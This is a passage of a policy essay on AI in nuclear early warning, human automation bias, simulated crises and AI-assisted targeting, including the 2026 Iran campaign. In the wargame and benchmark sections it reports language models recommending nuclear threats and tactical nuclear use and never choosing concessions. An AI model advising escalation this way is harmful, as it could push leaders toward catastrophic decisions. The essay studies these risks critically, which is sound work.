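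American early warning systems will also have to handle more kinds of data. The military is adding many smaller satellites to the few large ones that now provide the first sign of a launch. Hays notes that the current satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, while many newer systems that may contribute data have not. A report from a certified satellite might be enough to wake the president, but nobody has settled how much weight to give a weaker signal from an uncertified one, or how to certify an AI program that combines data from both.

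China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says the country is building capabilities in strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. It discusses military AI separately and does not say that AI is part of nuclear warning. Saalman reports that a Chinese state missile company began work in 2015 on deep learning and on combining data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles. These projects would be useful for nuclear warning, but it is still an inference that Chinese commanders use AI for it.

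India has published still less. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman found Indian envoys unwilling to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. India may have a programme it does not want to disclose, or there may be little to discuss.

Saalman's survey does not cover Russia. Hays forecasts that both Russia and China will build increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda assume, more cautiously, that AI mainly helps nuclear-armed states with maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

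## How far leaders and analysts trust machine advice

A warning program can affect a nuclear decision only through the people who read its output, and they may believe false warnings or ignore correct ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should instead rely on other evidence or one's own judgement. An officer who reports an attack because the screen shows one, even though the radars detect nothing, makes an error of commission. An officer who misses real signs of an attack because the program raised no alarm makes an error of omission.

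The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is sound. Someone with calibrated trust relies on a machine as much as its performance justifies. They may rely on it heavily to count aircraft on a runway but very little to guess what a foreign leader intends.

### Why a better machine can lead to worse decisions

If a program misreads ten of every 100 unclear satellite images and analysts catch eight of the mistakes, two wrong readings get through. If an improved version misreads only four, but the analysts have come to trust it and catch only one, three wrong readings get through, even though the program makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

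There is some evidence that people rely too much on machine advice when it is consistently accurate, because they see few failures to remind them to check it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

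Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says researchers have studied this kind of error less. In the work it reviews, some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was far more accurate than people and explained its reasoning.

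### Experiments with pilots and students

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right.

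The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments showed to be wrong. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Asking officers whether they trust a program may therefore reveal little about whether they will check it.

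*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes the published version of this research as finding that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That was true only when the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67, and those without it to 83.68. The aid led to 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. In nuclear warning, a rare mistake could be thousands of times worse than a routine one.

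Professional experience does not remove automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other ways to check for a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In related research, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An inquiry into a false alarm could therefore easily miss automation bias if it relied on officers' own accounts.

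Nuclear forces often require two people to act together so that no one can launch a weapon alone. A second person may do less to catch a machine's mistakes if both are looking at the same screen. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews using an automated aid were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission in that experiment but not errors of omission, probably because a trained person can question a doubtful instruction but has nothing to question when the system gives no alert. Accountability may reduce both kinds of error. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally responsible for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But it made no significant difference when experimenters assigned pilots that responsibility,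 so commanders may not be able to create a sense of responsibility by ordering it.

### Knowledge of AI and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or not by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

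People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

The curve measures reliance, not error, because it counts how often people changed their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. Its upper end is also uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The result still suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officials trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

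Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as sex and skill at the task.

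The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether anyone had tested the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described it as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they did not. The two figures were almost the same for the public. This is the experiment's best sign of calibrated trust, because the cadets responded to a reason for trusting the adviser and not just to the fact that it was a machine.

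Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make under-trust far more common than over-trust. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But they used 1,592 trials from the public, and 702 people with five easy rounds each would have received AI advice only about 1,580 times in total. The count therefore seems to include people who kept their first answer because the advice matched it.

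Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The results are encouraging, but a cadet doing a ten-second recognition task is in a very different situation from a general reading an intelligence assessment. The experiment also did not test errors of omission. The cadets took part three years after the public did, when people had seen much more of AI, so training may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

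### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a complicated chain of human and machine failures, in which the automated aid made an error and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings helped it go uncorrected.

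Automation bias explains only part of what happened in these cases, though they are often given as examples of it. Where procedures require a crew to rely on the automatic settings, a crew member who does so may be following orders rather than failing to think. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction about military AI in general. Teaching operators about bias will not help much if their checklist still requires them to trust the machine. Strategic Air Command changed its checklist after the false alarms of June 1980.

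People discovered the Patriot's errors quickly because two aircraft were missing. A nuclear command has far fewer chances to learn from its errors this way.

### Whether a nuclear command can learn how much to trust

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology. In the first, enthusiasm exceeds the technology's performance, and automation bias is most likely. In the second, disappointment or accidents leave a "trust gap", in which people think the technology is worse than it is. In the third, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

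Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities.

The sequence is a useful description, but an organisation may not reach the third stage. Horowitz acknowledges that accidents can reverse adoption, and that people with more knowledge may avoid some of the earlier mistakes. Calibration also depends on feedback. With repeating rifles, generals could see in battle which side was firing faster.

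A nuclear command never sees how its programs handle a real attack. Suppose one warning program would detect 99 per cent of attacks and another only half, and both give equally few false alarms. After 20 years of peace their records would look the same, and the officers who used them would have no reason to trust one more than the other. A long clean record would also encourage officers to stop checking.

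Exercises can supply some of the missing experience. Instructors could occasionally make a training copy of the program report a false attack or fail to report a simulated one, and see whether officers noticed. The missed-attack test matters more, because training seems less effective at reducing errors of omission. The exercise would have to be kept separate from the live system, as the 1979 training tape showed. Even then, officers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

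Experience also goes out of date when the software changes. Officers who have spent two years learning how one model behaves may know little about its replacement, which could be better on average but worse on the cases they had learned to leave to the old model. A command that updates its model every few months might never reach the third stage with any version.

Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might help guard against automation bias in missile warning. This is sensible for a state that can wait because its second-strike forces are secure. But even in such a state, officers who distrusted a program's finding that an alarm was false would lose the extra time that AI was supposed to give them.

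### Why advice in prose is harder to check

A program that labels an aircraft friendly or hostile gives its user one claim to accept or reject. A language model that summarises 40 intelligence reports may make 30 claims, get two of them wrong and leave out an important fact. Its user could check most of the summary and still miss an important error. Over-reliance is also harder for researchers to measure in this case, because it is not obvious whether a user who corrects only one of the two errors has relied on the model too much.

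*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that over-reliance on language models is harder to measure and reduce because the models converse, give long and complex answers, and handle many kinds of tasks. It adds that their fluent and possibly persuasive prose may worsen automation bias. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2023 comparison in which people who looked for information with ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. The comparison used an early version of ChatGPT. Today's models are much more reliable, which could lead people to check them less, as with the satellite images.

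### Models as leaders in simulated crises

Officials who take advice from language models would benefit from knowing what the models tend to recommend. The first studies appeared in 2024 and tested models that have since been superseded. Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in wargames between invented countries, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

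In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from about 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

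In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets near the fighting. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or passed each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
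| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column depends on how the simulation represented accidents. With a small probability, it replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once in the tournament.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may not be in another, and that safety tests should therefore vary the time pressure. This caution is justified, although the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may also have affected the model's behaviour.

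The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The rules encouraged this. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Two games ended when a nuclear strike on the last turn counted as a knockout, whereas a real government would have to expect retaliation. Payne also told one side that its leader was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios warned the aggressor that the opportunity might not return.

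Payne replies to a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This helps explain why the models differed from one another, but not why all of them escalated. The scoring is an obvious possible cause of that escalation, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often such models would recommend nuclear use to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

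### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the scoring and asked eight American and Chinese models for advice directly. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop others from building them. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that needed advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model received every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

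In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that picked either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

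GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters. If it had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn of a 16-turn game, and the turns were independent, it would use nuclear weapons in about 28 per cent of games. In Payne's tournament it used them in 64 per cent. The length of the games can explain part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

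The models often gave inconsistent answers. The table shows the results when Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, with the options in random order.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
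| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that lets the models' answers vary. But an official who asks a question only once cannot tell how often the model would give the same answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once. Consistency does not guarantee caution either. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

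The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding pressure, through sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response, increased the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues rightly avoid calling the differences between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

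The multiple-choice format also excluded some answers the models would have given. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "none of the above" and asked for an alternative. On arms control, models chose this option in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models did.

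### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Both studies measure what models recommend, not how leaders respond. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises. If leaders followed wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did, about 8 per cent of the time, the advice would lead to a threat in 1.6 per cent of crises. At the public's rate, it would be 3.6 per cent. Nobody knows whether the rates from an aircraft-spotting task would hold in a nuclear crisis, where leaders would be more frightened but would also have more advisers with whom to debate the decision.

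An adviser can also influence a decision without recommending anything extreme, by leaving options out. If a staff officer asks a model for four options and none of them is a concession, the president may never consider one. This would be an error of omission, which training did not reduce. Payne's models never made a concession, even when they were losing, which gives some reason for concern. It is somewhat reassuring that the benchmark's models often chose not to escalate and suggested conditional deals when the format allowed them.

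Simulations in which AI models play leaders are therefore better for finding the models' weaknesses than for predicting outcomes. They can show that a deadline or a change of country alters a model's advice, and a defence ministry could use that finding to reject a model or to change how its staff phrase their questions. To learn whether the advice would change decisions, researchers would have to give officials a model's advice, some of it subtly wrong, and compare their choices with those of officials who worked without it. Jensen and colleagues also call for studies of people working with models.

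### Using models to study escalation

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accepts that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons but wants the Pentagon to use AI to anticipate how adversaries would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines American planners considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of Chinese leaders and forces might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. The numbers are invented for illustration. Commanders would treat such an estimate as one input among several.

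Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Human planners also have to forecast nuclear crises from very few cases. Payne, too, sees value in models that can play thousands of games across different scenarios, provided researchers first compare the models' reasoning with people's.

An estimate of 2 per cent is hard to check, because showing that it should have been 6 would take dozens of attacks on Hainan. Payne's tournament could compare forecasts with what the opponent did. The models forecast ordinary moves fairly well, but did much worse when an opponent under a deadline suddenly changed its behaviour, which is when planners would most need a forecast. In one game, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear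 campaign.

A precise percentage would also encourage automation bias. A president told there is a 2 per cent chance of losing Honolulu may treat the figure as a measurement, even though another run of the same model might have produced 7 per cent. Describing it as one input among several does not help much if it is the only one expressed as a number.

The case for using models is much stronger before a crisis than during one. In peacetime, planners can run several models many times, and the variation that makes any single answer unreliable can help them find reactions they had not thought of. They also have time to ask specialists on China whether a surprising result makes sense. If a model finds a seemingly unlikely path to nuclear war, that may justify changing a war plan, even if nobody can say how likely the path is.

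## How AI targeting in conventional war could draw in nuclear forces

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state does something that its enemy unexpectedly sees as escalatory. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen argued that a large conventional campaign could damage an enemy's nuclear forces even if nobody had decided to attack them. Armies now use AI to choose targets for such campaigns, which lets them hit far more sites in a day but gives people less time to ask what else each site is used for.

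### Shared missiles, bases and sensors

Conventional attacks can reach nuclear forces because conventional and nuclear forces overlap, which specialists call entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment describes several forms of it. Some missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Nuclear and conventional units may share bases and support. Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear weapons, or the systems that command them and warn of attack.

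China's DF-26 is a road-mobile missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting DF-26s they believe are conventional. If some turned out to be nuclear, the Americans would have destroyed part of China's nuclear deterrent by mistake, which China would see as extremely escalatory.

Attacks on sensors and communications may be a bigger problem than attacks on missiles. Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten dual-use command and warning systems, even those in space or far from the fighting. For example, the American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and help defences intercept them, so China or Russia would have an ordinary military reason to attack those satellites in a conventional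 war.

The victim of such an attack might fear a disarming strike was next. *Escalation through Entanglement* describes two less familiar dangers. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim concludes that the enemy is blinding it before using nuclear weapons. In the "damage-limitation window", a state that is losing the sensors it needs to destroy or intercept enemy missiles may feel it has to act while it still can. Both can affect a state with a secure second strike, so building more submarines would not remove them.

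### A strike on a shared missile unit

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and American commanders want to stop conventional missiles from hitting their air bases. The table traces one mistaken strike on a DF-26 unit that also has a nuclear role.

| Step | What happens | How a person could catch the error | How volume and speed get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A program finds the unit's launchers in radar and satellite images | An analyst asks whether the images could distinguish nuclear launchers from conventional ones | Analysts look mainly at what the program flags |
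| Identification | The program matches the unit to a three-year-old database entry that lists it as conventional | An analyst checks the date and calls a specialist on China's nuclear forces | There are few such specialists, and they may use a separate network |
| Nomination | The program ranks the unit near the top of a target list and proposes a weapon | A planner compares the list with the sites that commanders have put off limits | The list changes every few minutes |
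| Approval | An officer approves the strike | The officer asks how Beijing would interpret the loss | Hundreds of other targets are waiting |
| Strike | Missiles destroy the launchers and a command post that handles both nuclear and conventional orders | Someone realises the mistake and contacts Beijing | Staff are already working on the next list |

This error can occur even when the program works as designed, because it finds real launchers and matches them to the entry it has. Analysts have the best chance of catching the error at identification, when they can still ask what the database leaves out, but that takes time. A campaign that hits 1,000 targets a day hits one every 86 seconds on average. If 20 teams work around the clock, each has about 29 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, each has less than six minutes.

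Chinese officers would then have to judge whether the United States was starting a disarming attack. They would know that a nuclear unit and its command post had stopped responding, but not that an old database entry had caused the strike. Suppose they had put the chance of a disarming attack at 1 per cent, and that such a loss is five times as likely in a disarming attack as in a conventional campaign. Their estimate would rise to about 5 per cent. If they lost three such sites and treated the losses as independent, it would rise to about 56 per cent.

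If one program had put every command post and radar at the top of the same target list, their losses would be linked. A list sorted by type produces a burst of strikes on the same kind of site, which is also how a disarming attack might begin. Officers who did not know how the Americans chose their targets could mistake the burst for a deliberate attempt to disarm their country.

An apology for a mistaken strike might not help. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. This happened because the CIA had misidentified the building and military databases still showed the embassy at its old address. Many Chinese officials never accepted that explanation.

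### How nuclear powers have reacted to attacks on their forces

The scenario assumes that a nuclear power would react strongly to the loss of a few shared sites. Russia's behaviour in the Ukraine war is evidence against this. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones launched from lorries inside Russia damaged or destroyed long-range bombers at several air bases in one day. Ukraine's security service said the drones could use AI to continue their missions if they lost their signal. Russia's published policy treats an attack on sites needed for nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack.

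This suggests that leaders can absorb conventional attacks on nuclear forces without overreacting. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. The attacks also left Russia's silos and submarines untouched. If American missiles had hit the same radar and bombers, Russian officers would have found it much harder to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming.

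Kunertova concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, because states respond to what an attack hits and whom it kills. In the scenario, likewise, Beijing would care about losing a nuclear unit whether software or an officer had chosen the target. AI matters because it could make such a strike more likely or lead to several at once.

North Korea may be the most dangerous place for this kind of error. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the country said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. South Korea plans to use conventional weapons against the North's nuclear forces. The North would have good reason to interpret a conventional strike on a command post as the start of a disarming attack, even if the South had aimed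 only at the artillery staff in the same bunker.

### AI targeting before the Iran war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor says the three men inside were labourers driving home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm.

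If the survivor is right, the program correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged it as hostile. Human observers had overlooked the vehicle, so without Maven people might never have had to judge it. Better detection gives people more objects to judge, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

Maven has also made recognition errors. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, it was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Recognition programs have improved much since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate today's version is.

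Both armies in Ukraine try to cause such errors. The Modern War Institute reports that they have deployed many decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar echoes of real equipment, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them. Decoys that protect a nuclear-armed state's launchers could also make a shared unit harder to recognise as nuclear.

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the best-known case of hurried review of AI-generated targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that error rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were marked by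 mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

According to Abraham, the model made the errors and officers missed them because they rushed. They could have spent longer on each name, but their commanders wanted targets quickly. The supply of targets had also grown. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that another Israeli system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year.

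### The Iran campaign of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House says American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported nearly all of the American strikes.

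By then Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for all the radar stations, missile batteries or communications nodes, ranked by importance. It also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

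Accounts differ about how much of this a language model did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Planners had compiled the list of fixed targets over decades. If Albergotti is right, the first day's pace depended heavily on that earlier work.

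On that first day, an American missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people The New York Times (2026) interviewed about the preliminary inquiry.

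Correct information about the Iranian primary school existed before the US attack. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese article relaying American press reports, says that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

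There is no public evidence that a model misidentified the school. The root cause was stale data, and Albergotti's sources argue that AI might have prevented the disaster by comparing old and new images. It is harder to establish whether haste contributed. Under normal practice, people would have reviewed the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and the warning had sat unread for about seven years. But with more than 1,000 targets to hit on the first day, reviewers had little reason to spend extra time on one that seemed settled.

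Over-reliance on software also seems to have contributed to the error. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, but by September investigators listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes. The two accounts are compatible, because staff who wrongly believe that a program checks for old data will check less carefully themselves. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so this remains an account from unnamed officials.

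A check by the Israeli military might have helped, but two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed the target with it beforehand. Mistakes of this kind predate AI targeting. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians.

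Nobody knows whether AI has made such errors more or less frequent. Shabibi found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017, but the United States has not disclosed which strikes used it. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that the military now says it cannot tell whether specific strikes used machine learning. Without that record, even the military cannot calculate the error rate of strikes that used AI.

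### What the record shows about nuclear targeting

Minab closely matches the identification step in the Taiwan scenario. The main database listed a site as military, somebody elsewhere in the system knew it had another use, and the warning never reached the people choosing targets. Secrecy could make this problem worse with nuclear forces. China would try to hide which of its units had nuclear roles, and American analysts who found out might keep the information on networks that few targeting officers could use.

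On the other hand, American intelligence agencies have much more reason to study China's missile brigades than Iran's schools, so planners would probably have marked many shared sites long before a war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, so they do not get them. Militaries might well ask for features that prevent nuclear war, however.

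The targets hit in Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites, together about 27 per cent of the total. In China or Russia, these categories are the most likely to include systems that also serve nuclear forces. Suppose a campaign against China targeted the same number of these sites, and 1 in 100, or about 35, had a nuclear role. If reviewers caught nine in ten of those, three or four would still be struck.

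Commanders can accept an error rate in conventional strikes that would be intolerable if the strikes might hit nuclear forces. If 1 per cent of 13,000 conventional strikes hit the wrong target, there are 130 mistakes, some of them terrible, but the campaign continues. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military has to check them to learn from its mistakes, but there might be no time to learn after a mistaken strike on a nuclear command post.

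The same record is poor evidence that AI could guide a deliberate disarming strike, because a conventional campaign can succeed while missing many targets. A program that recognised 60 of 100 launchers would be useful to an army, but a first strike that relied on it would be disastrous because the other 40 could retaliate. After nine months of war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Iran does not need nuclear weapons or long-range missiles to do that, so its continued attacks do not prove that a nuclear arsenal would survive. They do show that a military can quickly choose thousands of targets without disarming its enemy.

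Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The war is therefore evidence of how American officers chose and checked targets under pressure, but not of how a nuclear-armed country would have interpreted the strikes.

### Whether faster war shortens nuclear decisions

AI might also raise the nuclear danger even if no nuclear forces are hit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that if AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear that it could lose, or its leaders could die, before anyone had made a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch on warning or let local commanders fire nuclear weapons. Speed also encourages people to rely on intuition when they most need to think slowly. Senior security officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also warned that AI leaves less time for decisions.

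Horowitz replies that nuclear-armed states already allow for conventional defeat in their war plans. Many situations in which they would consider using nuclear weapons begin with a conventional war going badly, so planners have long had to think about making stressful decisions quickly. On this view, even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

The Iran war has since strengthened Horowitz's argument. American forces chose and hit targets extremely fast, but Iran did not collapse. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Software can cut the time needed to pick a target from hours to minutes, but troops, ships and ammunition still move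 at their old pace. A large country is therefore unlikely to lose a conventional war in a few hours, though the risk is greater for a small country that borders one with a much stronger army.

Horowitz's reply is weaker if the leaders themselves are in danger. Khamenei died on the first day. A plan to use nuclear weapons after weeks of defeats does not help a government whose only authorised decision-maker is dead within hours, and leaders in Pyongyang may have drawn that conclusion. The obvious remedy is to delegate launch authority in peacetime, but this brings risks of accidental or rogue launch. Intelligence about Khamenei's location probably contributed more to his death than fast targeting software did, but a frightened government may not make that distinction.

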